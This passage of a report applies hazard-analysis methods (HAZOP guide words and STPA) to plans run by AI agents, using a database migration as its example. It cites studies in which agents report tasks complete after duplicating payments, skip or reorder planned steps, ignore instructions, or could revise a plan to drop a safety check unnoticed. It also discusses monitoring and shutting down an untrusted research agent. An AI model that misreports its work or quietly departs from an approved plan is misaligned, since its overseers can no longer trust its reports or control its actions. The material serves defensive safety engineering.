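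The comparison also misses some errors. It checks only the final state, so an agent could make a private file public, change it back and pass. It can't detect an agent reading confidential records, because reading changes nothing. Pysklo and colleagues also leave out internal side effects such as notifications, which they consider irrelevant to their tasks. These could matter a great deal in the database move, where an agent might send two million customers a notice intended for staff.

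The comparison also comes too late to prevent errors on a live system, and if the system is busy, other people's changes would be mixed up with the agent's. The database plan partly avoids this mixing by stopping writes, so any change to the old database between steps 2 and 7 is suspicious. The comparison works best in a rehearsal, where the agent runs the plan on a test copy while a program looks for unexpected changes. A rehearsal will not reveal an action that the agent takes only under live conditions.

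### Limiting what the agent can do

The company can also shorten the list of possible actions. Suppose it gives the agent only seven fixed commands, one for each of the first seven steps, with the database names built in, and a person does the deletion. There are then 8 × 7 = 56 ways to insert one extra action, and a reviewer can go through them all in an afternoon.

Some of the 56 are still dangerous. If the agent runs the copy command again after the switch, it will overwrite customers' new changes. Once the reviewer has found this, the company can block the command from running after the switch. Bolton's method could also search a list this short for harmful combinations of two or three errors.

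The limit has to be in the permissions and not just in the instructions, because instructions did not stop Replit's agent. A limit on tools can be much weaker than it looks. If one of the permitted tools runs scripts, the agent can do anything the script's permissions allow, and the number of possible actions is unlimited again. Two permissions that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when an agent can both read customer records and send email.

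Nor do limits prevent omissions, since an agent with seven safe commands can still skip the backup test.

The main drawback is that the agent can't deal with anything unexpected, such as 400 records that differ. It would have to stop and ask for wider access, which the company could grant for those records only and withdraw after the repair. Someone under pressure at two in the morning might instead give it full control of both databases.

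## Errors of timing and actions that run in parallel

Limiting which actions an agent can take doesn't control when it takes them, and a correct action can do harm if taken at the wrong time. Tew and Bridges's set of guide words has none for a late step, whereas the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard has "early" and "late" for clock time and "before" and "after" for the order of steps. SHERPA and STPA also have timing categories.

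A reviewer should consider four matters separately:

| Matter | Example from the database plan | Guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent switches the application over before comparing the databases | Out of sequence, before, after |
| Moment | The agent stops writes an hour after the maintenance window opens | Early, late |
| Duration | The comparison takes nine hours in a four-hour window | More, less |
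| Interval between a check and the action that relies on it | The agent confirms that nobody is using the old database, then deletes it six hours later | None directly |

An agent can get the interval wrong even if every step is in order, on time and at normal speed.

### When a check goes out of date

Programmers call it a "time of check to time of use" problem when a check goes out of date before the program acts on it. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and book it after somebody else has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed 66 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks from an existing test for agents and judged that this problem could arise in 56 of them. The count doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

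Much of the delay is the time the model takes to generate its next step. In the tasks that used Slack, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the check and the action. Combining the two in a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting users' requests to discourage vulnerable plans had much less effect; Lilienthal and Hong found that it reduced the number of such plans only from 55 to 53.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness to be widespread among ten web-browsing agents. A page can change while the agent is deciding where to click, so the click may land on an advertisement that has just loaded. Checking the page again immediately before the click reduced the gap between check and click from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

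Human approval can create a much longer gap. If a manager approves a deletion on Friday and the agent carries it out on Monday, the approval is based on three-day-old information.

### Two safe plans that lose records

In a step-by-step review, the team considers what happens if the agent skips a step or moves it within the plan's sequence, but assumes that nothing else is changing the same data. If a second agent is working at the same time, any of its steps can fall between any two steps of the first agent's plan.

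Two plans with m and n steps, each keeping its own order, can interleave in

C(m + n, m) = (m + n)! ÷ (m! × n!)

ways. This is the number of ways to choose which of the m + n places the first plan's steps will take. For plans of eight and five steps, the answer is 1,287. Adding a third plan of five steps raises it to about 11 million.

Suppose a second agent adds new customers to the company's database every night. Its plan has five steps:

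1. fetch the day's file of new customers
2. remove duplicates
3. add the rest to the customer database
4. check that they are there
5. delete the file

The database agent's "stop writes" step blocks the application, but the nightly agent connects to the database directly. The copying tool works from a snapshot of the database taken when copying began, and the later comparison uses the same snapshot.

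On the night of the move, the database agent starts copying. The nightly agent then adds 300 customers to the old database, confirms that they are there and deletes the file. The database agent finishes copying, finds that the new database matches the snapshot, switches the application over and deletes the old database. The 300 customers' records are lost, because neither the new database nor the earlier backup contains them.

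Both agents followed their plans, and all their checks passed. Either plan would have been safe alone. If each step takes effect when it starts, 401 of the 1,287 possible orderings of the steps lose the records. In the others, the nightly agent adds the customers early enough for the copy to include them, or it finds that the old database is gone and keeps the file.

A team might find the problem by applying "part of" to "stop writes" and asking what else can write to the database. But someone would have to know about the nightly job, which isn't in the database plan. The job's own review probably wouldn't help, since the company may have approved it long before anyone planned the move. The expanded plan's week-long wait offers some protection, because the nightly agent would connect to the old database again the next night and someone could notice.

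The reviewer can compare steps in pairs, one from each sequence, instead of examining all 1,287 orders. This gives 8 × 5 = 40 pairs, and the reviewer can discard any pair in which the steps use different data or neither step changes anything.

### Interleaved tasks in the cockpit

Written procedures can also falsely suggest that people do one task at a time. For *Concurrent Task Demands in the Cockpit* (2003), Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi observed 60 flights on Boeing 737s and compared the pilots' work with their airlines' manuals. The manuals implied that pilots did tasks in a fixed order, at times they chose, and without interruption. In practice, a first officer might be checking the taxi route, listening to the radio and finishing calculations left over from before departure, all at the same time. The observers took notes instead of counting events, so the study shows how tasks conflict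 but not how often.

In one reported incident, a crew put off setting the flaps because there was snow on the taxiway. The delay was sensible, but it removed the usual cue for setting them. The pilots were discussing an earlier equipment problem when the control tower unexpectedly told them they were next to take off. They rushed through the last part of the checklist, missed the earlier part, and never set the flaps.

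Dismukes reports in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (2006) that an omitted routine step was pivotal in five of 27 major US airline accidents involving crew error. Of 75 pilot reports that clearly described a memory failure, 74 involved forgetting to do something the pilot had intended to do, and one involved forgetting information.

Dismukes also describes an experiment in which people answering blocks of questions remembered to return to an interrupted block 48% of the time. A four-second pause at the start of the interruption raised this to 65%, whether the screen showed a reminder or was blank. A message saying that the interruption had ended raised it to 90%.

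These percentages don't apply to AI agents, but an interrupted agent also needs a cue, and a written record of completed steps can provide one. Loukopoulos and colleagues tentatively suggest tying critical actions to fixed points in a procedure and setting conditions that a crew must meet before continuing. These conditions are in effect hold points.

### Conflicts between AI agents

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent communication failures between agents are really conflicts over shared data. One type is the *stale read*, in which an agent acts on information that another agent has since changed. In a *lost update*, two agents edit the same version of a file, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. In a *stale correction*, an agent starts following a plan before a correction reaches it. Agents are especially prone to these conflicts because they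 may spend minutes thinking between reading something and acting on it.

Yang and colleagues cite persuasive evidence from a test in which coding agents with separate working copies scored 63.3%, a single agent scored 57.2%, and multiple agents without separate copies scored 55.5%. They also attribute a broad category of failures called "inter-agent misalignment" to stale or inconsistent information, but that is their interpretation, and some of those failures may have other causes.

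Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a timing error between two agents on a live computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. The other had to make a trial copy of one of those services for a later release. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second copied the faulty version before the first repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still contained the fault and would have received customers' traffic at the next release.

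Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. Assigning each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because they already changed different ones. The case illustrates the warning in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

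Lyu and colleagues found that agents working without coordination reached an acceptable result in only 13% of trials across ten pairs of tasks. They designed the pairs to conflict, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Single-agent tests that give every run a private copy of the services, as those of Pysklo and colleagues do, can't measure this rate.

### Actions done twice

An agent's retry can also conflict with its earlier request. Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply. The service may never have received the request, may have made the charge, or may still be processing it. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

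*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When a charge or other action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, they sent the request again, and both took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with duplicated actions.

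Being able to check an action sometimes made agents more likely to duplicate it. They duplicated about 30% of non-repeatable actions that they could check, compared with 13% of actions that they could not check. When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

Waiting before the check helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. Li proves this by comparing a request that never ran with one that is slow. In the first case, the agent must eventually resend the request to finish the job. If the slow request takes longer than the agent waits before resending, the agent can't tell the two cases apart until it has already sent the duplicate.

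### Software remedies

Database engineers have dealt with these problems for decades. Four of their remedies would help with the two-agent example:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Use in the example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lock*: while one agent is using an object, others cannot change it | Changes by others in the middle of a task | The nightly agent cannot write to the old database during the move | Agents may wait a long time, or wait for each other indefinitely |
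| *Idempotent action*: repeating it has no further effect | Duplicates after a retry | If the nightly agent gets no reply, it can add the 300 customers again safely | Does not stop other agents' changes |
| *Transaction with compensating steps*: each action has a prepared reversal | A task left half finished | If the move fails after the switch, the agent points the application back to the old database | Some actions have no reversal |
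| *Re-checking at the moment of acting* | Decisions based on old information | Just before the switch, the agent compares the new database with the live old one and finds 300 extra customers | A short gap remains unless the check and the action are a single operation |

Locks suit quick programs better than slow agents. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, agents using locks blocked each other completely an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4% faster than agents taking turns. Another standard method lets agents work freely but makes one start again if their work conflicts. It was slower than taking turns and had an 83% higher token cost.

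Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting a customer's balance to £50 twice still leaves it at £50, but adding £50 twice credits the customer with £100. A service can make actions of this second kind safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique label for each request, and ignoring any repeat with the same label. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key.

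Having a program attach the key is safer than leaving it to the agent. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time.

The agent or its software has to prepare compensating steps in advance, because an action can destroy the information needed to reverse it. The system built by Lyu and colleagues, for instance, saves a database's contents before deleting it. It also holds back irreversible actions, such as payments and emails, until the agents earlier in the agreed order have finished. Reversing an action may not undo all the harm. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer had still paid twice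 until the refund.

Lyu and colleagues mainly propose notifying an agent when something it has read changes, so that it can repair only the affected part of its work. Their agents finished 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, but in five of 100 trials they misjudged whether a notification mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for drafting documents, but saving an hour on a database move isn't worth the risk. The company should postpone the nightly job and give it the new database's address.

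### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can cover most of these problems by adding six questions to the usual guide words. The first two apply to the whole plan and the others to each step:

- What else could read or change the same data while the plan is running, including other agents, scheduled jobs and people?
- If something interrupts the agent, how will it know where to resume and which checks to repeat?
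- What happens if this step starts late, or is still running when the next one begins?
- Which earlier check or approval does this step rely on, and what could have changed since?
- If the agent gets no reply, could the first attempt still be running, and is it safe to try again?
- What happens if another agent acts on the same data just before or just after this step?

The agent that wrote the plan may not know the answer to the first question, but the reviewer can check the database server's connection log, which would show the nightly agent. A log covering only the past week could omit a job that runs once a month.

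## Unsafe control actions in STPA compared with guide words

The nightly agent and the database agent both followed their plans, but the company still lost 300 customers' records. STPA is meant for accidents of this kind, in which every part works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut down the engines, as it should have on landing, while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

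### From losses to causes

STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent. For the database move, these could be permanently losing customer records, leaving customers unable to use the application, leaking private data, and breaking the law. Analysts then list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. "Only one copy of the records exists" is a hazard, because a disk failure would then destroy them. The company can prevent this hazard by keeping a second copy, even though it can't rule out disk failures.

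In the second step, analysts draw a *control structure*, a diagram showing which people or systems command which others and what information comes back. In the database move, a manager gives the agent its task, the agent sends commands to the servers, and the results return to the agent. The nightly agent would appear as another controller of the same database, with no line connecting it to the database agent. A reviewer might notice the conflict from the drawing alone, if somebody knew the nightly agent existed.

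The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, which are commands, or missing commands, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is an aircraft's automatic brakes engaging during a normal take-off. They insist on stating the context, because engineers would never include an action that was always unsafe. They also tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work.

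Finally, analysts look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action. Often the controller's model of the system is wrong. For example, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking, and the brake controller could register the aircraft as stopped. Analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect, perhaps because a part fails.

### Four types and eight guide words

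A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not provide it
- the controller provides it, and this causes a hazard
- the controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long

The last type applies only to actions that continue for some time, such as braking. When an action has an amount or a direction, the second type also includes too much, too little and the wrong direction.

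The table matches these types with Tew and Bridges's guide words, plus two from other sets.

| Guide word | Closest match in STPA |
|---|---|
| Skip | Not provided |
| Part of, less | Provided, but not enough; or stopped too soon |
| More | Provided, but too much; or applied too long |
| Out of sequence | Too early, or in the wrong order |
| Late (other sets) | Too late |
| Repeated (other sets) | Provided when it has already taken effect |
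| Other than, reverse | Provided for the wrong object or in the wrong direction, and often not provided for the right one |
| As well as | Provided, if the extra action is in the control structure |
| Missing | No type of its own; a gap in the procedure is a possible cause of "not provided" |
| No direct match | Provided exactly as planned, in a context that makes it unsafe |

Guide words also have no direct match for missing or misleading feedback, which STPA analysts examine in the fourth step. SHERPA's retrieval errors are the closest equivalent. However, STPA leaves out deviations that lead to no listed loss. A HAZOP team would record a deviation that causes nothing worse than an hour's delay, but an STPA analyst would record it only if the company had listed delay as a loss.

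Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can have the wrong content, timing or duration. But the types don't give analysts a complete list of contexts. Analysts have to think of those themselves, and the possible contexts are as open-ended as the possible wrong actions.

### Applying both methods to the deletion

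Here are some results of applying each method to "delete the old database":

| Method | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guide words | Skip | The old database stays on the server and takes up storage |
| Guide words | Out of sequence | The agent deletes it before checking the new database for faults |
| Guide words | As well as | The agent also deletes the backups stored beside it |
| Guide words | Other than | The agent deletes the new database |
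| STPA | Not provided | The old database remains, full of private data, on a server that no longer gets security updates |
| STPA | Provided | The agent deletes it while a court case obliges the company to preserve the original records |
| STPA | Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes it before the first backup of the new database has finished |
| STPA | Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single command |

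Guide words and STPA both help the team find ways the deletion could go wrong, but STPA also covers circumstances in which a deletion that goes exactly to plan would cause a loss.

In the court case example, no step deviates from the procedure. The agent deletes the right database at the right time and meets every precondition in the six-field form, including approval from a manager who has not heard about the court case. The backup from step 3 preserves the records for 90 days, but a court case can last for years.

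Looking for the causes of an unsafe control action leads to a remedy. Suppose the company's lawyers send notices about court cases to heads of department, and nobody passes them on to the database manager. The control structure would show no route for the notices to reach the manager or the agent. The company could keep a register of records it must preserve and have the server refuse to delete them.

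A team using guide words might find the same problem if, for example, "missing" led someone to suggest checking with the lawyers first, and an STPA analyst might overlook it by not thinking of court cases. STPA's advantage is that its second type of unsafe control action directs attention to the circumstances of every action, whereas most of the guide words direct it to the operator's errors.

### Long sequences and the cost of setting up

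An STPA control structure shows who controls what, but not the order of the steps. An analyst can record "the agent switches the application over before comparing the databases" as an unsafe control action, but needs the plan as well as the diagram to think of it. A procedural HAZOP team considers the order as it works through the steps, which is a real advantage for a 50-step start-up procedure in which much of the danger lies in the order.

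STPA can also produce a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, note that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of STPA's four types per action. With four kinds of cause for each, there would be 320 loss scenarios. The expanded database plan has twelve steps, so it would need 48 prompts with STPA's four types and 96 with the eight guide words. This comparison understates the work STPA requires, because one prompt can lead to several contexts and the analyst must draw the control structure first.

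*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That much work is worthwhile for a service that runs for years, but too much for a plan that an agent will carry out tonight. However, a company could reuse much of the control structure, because its servers, permissions and managers don't change with every job.

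Language models can draft some of the entries. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the losses, hazards and control structure for an aircraft's brakes. Reviewers judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. The scenario score is hard to trust because the reviewers accepted all 22 scenarios about hazards from other systems that the researchers had included in the prompt, such as a satellite that could not collect data.

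### Published comparisons with HAZOP

In the 2018 *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison made so far, STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) notes that the handbook gives no direct references for these claims.

The strongest published result for STPA is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide, described by Leveson (2026) in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. An experienced HAZOP team had reviewed the system before it opened and produced 436 actions, but did not identify the need to close a gas supply valve when a unit called the methanator shut down. This gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same design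 and anticipated the cause, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

This is impressive, but the test favored STPA. It used an incident that the HAZOP was already known to have missed, so STPA could only match or beat HAZOP on it. A fairer test would also include hazards that the HAZOP had found and the company had fixed. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also appears to have co-written the study. Leveson accepts that very few scientific comparisons exist and that researchers still need to compare the costs of STPA and HAZOP.

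Heikkilä and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They studied driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port, sharing the roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and identified mostly similar scenarios, partly because HAZOP's guide words resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action. STPA was better suited to cases in which the system works as designed but still causes a hazard, but it required a much deeper understanding of the method. The comparison relied on the participants' judgement and was published without counts, so it can't be used to determine how many hazards either team missed.

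*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, compares STPA with three methods other than HAZOP. In 2021 they held three one-day workshops on automated mining, each with eight or nine people from the industry. All four methods produced similar information. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated STPA 3.25 for ease of learning, the lowest score, and 3.83 for effectiveness, the second highest. HAZID, a familiar and less structured way of identifying hazards, scored 3.78 on both. The differences in effectiveness are too small to mean much in a survey of so few people. Each method was given only 75 minutes, which is very little for people who have never drawn a control structure.

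None of these studies was designed to compare STPA with a procedural HAZOP. The fertiliser plant case suggests that STPA can find missing functions that an ordinary HAZOP overlooks. A procedural HAZOP team using the guide word "missing" might have done better than the plant's original team, but nobody has tested this.

### Applications to AI systems

Mylius proposed using STPA on the most advanced AI systems, whose developers had described only unstructured ways of finding hazards, such as workshops with experts. As a demonstration, Mylius analysed a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The analysis lists six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one loss and one hazard in detail. In one of the unsafe control actions, staff shut the agent down too late after an incident.

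The analysis shows that STPA can treat staff, monitoring software and an AI agent as parts of one system. It was done on paper, and no second team used another method for comparison, so it can't show how much STPA adds. The categories were also hard to apply. In one case, the software ordered a memory reset that didn't work, and Mylius lists this as an unsafe control action. By the handbook's definitions, the command was correct and its failure belongs in the fourth step. The misplacement does little harm because the analysis still records the problem.

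Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, went further and turned the results of an analysis into limits on an agent's tool calls. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. A user adds a private medical appointment at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague about the appointment in its email. Doshi and colleagues worked from what each person values to possible losses, and from there to two rules:

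- an email must not contain anything private from its recipient
- after every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each person attending

The analysis adapted STPA loosely and did not go through its four types of unsafe control action. The rules still correspond to two of those types, since one rule forbids an unsafe email and the other prevents a missing email.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, using a program that checks every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The researchers had only planned the software that would intercept a real agent's calls and the labels it would use to identify private data.

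In a third study, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. They treated the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. One hazard they found was that someone might email a report that still contained errors, so the tool now blocks emails and PDFs until the errors are gone, unless an engineer gives a written reason. The full analysis led to 21 rules for what the tool writes and eight for how it operates.

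Tetteh and colleagues built the tool and tested it on 20 adversarial prompts. The 21 writing rules raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight operating rules. A weaker pair recovered 12 writing rules and three operating rules. A program counted a rule as recovered if it found matching wording, so these figures don't measure how good the analysis was. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions.

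For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each of the four types, and the model must either fill it or explain why the type doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination, but the model could still fill every slot for the deletion and leave out the court case.

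## Flawed plans and faulty execution

When the agent deletes the old database in the middle of a court case, it is following the plan, so the harm comes from a *plan flaw*, a fault in the plan itself. If it deletes the wrong database, that is an *execution error*, a departure from the plan while carrying it out. Reason's distinction between mistakes and slips is much the same. Reviewers using a procedural HAZOP look mostly for execution errors.

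### The assumption that the procedure is right

A procedural HAZOP assumes that the procedure is largely right, so Tew and Bridges want inaccurate procedures rewritten first. The assumption is reasonable for a procedure that operators have used for years, because they have probably run into most of its faults.

The method finds some plan flaws, such as the two cooling-water steps in the wrong order. Experienced operators had been working around that mistake. But the team found it while looking for reasons an operator might do step 2 badly, and only one of the eight guide words, "missing", is aimed at the procedure itself.

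An agent's plan has none of this history. The agent may have written it a minute ago for a job that nobody has done before, so there is no practice to compare it with. If a program runs the plan as a fixed list of commands, nothing will correct steps that are in the wrong order.

Exact execution can make a small flaw worse. The tests in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) included 640 edits to 224 program files. Some edits specified their location by line number, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". When the text had moved by a single line since the agent read the file, these edits corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never caused this silent corruption, because the program rejected them if the text didn't match. A person making the change by hand would probably have noticed that the lines were wrong.

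### Two gaps in the database plan

The agent's original list ends with "compare old and new", "switch the application over" and "delete the old database". It includes no test of the application after the switch in step 7, and no way to restore a working system after the deletion in step 8 without losing customers' latest changes.

Suppose the new database contains every record, but the application only has permission to read it. The comparison passes and the switch goes as planned, but customers can't save anything. A team applying guide words to the switch in step 7 would consider whether the agent might forget it, make it too early, or point the application at the wrong database, but the agent has made none of these errors.

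At step 8, the same guide words lead the team to consider a deletion that is skipped, done too early or aimed at the wrong database. Even a correct deletion leaves a gap, because it removes the quickest way to recover. The guide word "Missing" could reveal both gaps, but only if someone on the team thinks of them.

### The first pass: the plan as written

A review in two passes deals with this more reliably. In the first pass, the reviewer assumes that the agent will carry out every step perfectly and checks four things:

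- **Goal.** Is this what the company wants, and would achieving it be safe?
- **Preconditions.** Will everything that a step needs be true when the agent reaches it?
- **Missing steps.** Does each part of the goal have a step that brings it about and a step that confirms it? Does something reverse each temporary change?
- **End state.** What will be true of the whole system after the last step, including anything the goal leaves out?

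One way to do this is to go through the plan and write down the state of the system after each step. For the original plan, two columns are enough to expose both gaps:

| After step | Can customers save changes? | Complete, up-to-date copies of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Stop writes | No | 1 (old database) |
| 3. Take a backup | No | 2 (old database, backup) |
| 5. Copy the data | No | 3 (old database, backup, new database) |
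| 7. Switch the application over | Unknown | 3, falling to 1 when a customer first changes something |
| 8. Delete the old database | Unknown | 1 (new database) |

"Unknown" marks the missing test. The last column shows that the danger starts at step 7, before anything has been deleted. Once a customer makes a change, only the new database is up to date, and switching back to the old one would lose that change. Waiting a week before the deletion therefore doesn't make the switch fully reversible. The agent also needs the backup of the new database that the six-field form required, or a record of new changes to apply to the old one.

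In the second pass, the reviewer applies the guide words to the corrected plan. This order avoids spending time on steps that the first pass removes, and ensures that the steps it adds get reviewed too. If the reviewer adds a safeguard during the second pass, such as another backup, they should go back and check that its preconditions hold.

### How often agents write flawed plans

Flawed plans were common in 2025 models. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 fields. In 1,109 of these cases, the model had to write a complete plan before acting, and a language model judged the plan against a reference solution. GPT-5 did best, with 74.5% of its plans correct, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

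| Share of complete plans with each error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an instruction or constraint | 16.4% | 24.4% | 43.7% |
| Faulty logic, such as a bad order or a missing prerequisite | 6.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| Leaves out a required subtask | 2.9% | 4.5% | 33.5% |

Current models probably do better, but the pattern of errors is still useful to a reviewer. The stronger models rarely left out part of the task. More often, they wrote a complete plan that broke a rule they had been given, so the reviewer should have the original instructions, not just the agent's summary of them.

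All the models did better when they chose only the next one to three actions and could see the results so far. GPT-5 was right in 77.4% of those cases, although its rate of faulty logic was higher, at 16.3%. This supports letting agents adjust as they work, but someone who approves one action at a time can't check the end state.

Two other results concern preconditions. When the researchers removed information that a task required, GPT-5 declined to write a plan only 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 19%, so a plan may rest on a guess about something like a server's name. When they added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Removing tools that the agent doesn't need may therefore improve its plan as well as limit the damage it can do.

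### What a program can check

Programs can do part of the first pass. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks plans for simulated household robots, using about 250 lines of rules for what each action requires and changes. For example, a robot can pick up an object only if it has found it and its hands are empty. The checker works through the plan in order, updating its record of the room, and stops at the first action whose requirements aren't met.

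The checker blocked 206 actions across four models and 38 tasks. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other checks. The gains for three planners with more structure were smaller and not statistically significant.

On an outside benchmark of 305 tasks, the checker did not change how often plans were correct. This is to be expected, because a plan to put the wrong cup in the cupboard can satisfy every precondition. Althoubi's check on shell commands has the same limit, because a correctly typed command to delete the live database would pass. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

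Reviewers also have to check the goal. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), a robot planner discards the harmful parts of an instruction and writes a goal from the rest. A judge, also a language model, then checks whether achieving this goal would leave the world in a dangerous state. If it would, the system refuses before planning. Otherwise, the judge later checks the plan against safety rules. It doesn't see the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe, so it can't be persuaded by it.

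None of the attacks in two sets of tests succeeded. On 97 long instructions, many of which mixed harmless requests with dangerous ones, the robot achieved the safe goal 83.5% of the time. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much hiding the explanation helped, and the tests focused more on harmful instructions than on careless plans. It still seems good for human reviewers to work out what a plan would do before reading the agent's reasons for it. The reasons are worth reading afterwards because they can expose a false belief, for example that the backup has been tested.

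Some facts will be missing when a plan is checked. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program that returns "safe", "unsafe" (with reasons) or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", the system asks the user. In simulation, the robot took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of its goal conditions. Such a checker detects only the hazards its rules describe. But if the rules for the database move included "no court order covers these records", the result would be "unknown" until someone asked the lawyers.

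### Agents that don't follow their plans

After both passes, the company has a plan it can approve, but the agent may not follow it. This is because a language model selects each action, and a plan in its instructions is only guidance unless other software enforces it.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Devstral-small did the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped or reordered phases but added almost none. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results.

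The agents' plans still affected what they did. Agents with a poor plan did worse than agents with no plan, so flaws in a plan matter even when agents don't follow it closely.

Liu and colleagues score compliance as

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share carried out in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of kinds of unplanned phase. If each step of the database plan counts as a phase, an agent that skipped only the backup test would score (7/8 × 7/8 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. An agent that did all eight steps and also deleted another team's database would score (1 × 1 × 8/9)^(1/3), or about 0.96.

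The score works for studying agents, which is its intended purpose, but it would be a poor test of whether an agent stayed within what was approved. The same is true of the scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026). Under that guide, extra actions generally don't count as deviations, and an agent that openly revises its plan is scored against the new version. An agent could revise the plan to remove the backup test and still get full marks, even though the person who approved the original would count that as a deviation.

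### Replanning and silent adjustment

Some changes to a plan are necessary. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) sets out three options for an agent whose plan no longer fits the situation: repair the plan, write a new one, or give up and refer the problem to someone else. Current systems mostly choose by convention, such as retrying a fixed number of times. The paper instead applies a penalty for differences between the old plan and the new one, and derives how large the penalty must be before an agent should keep a repaired plan even though a new one would otherwise be better.

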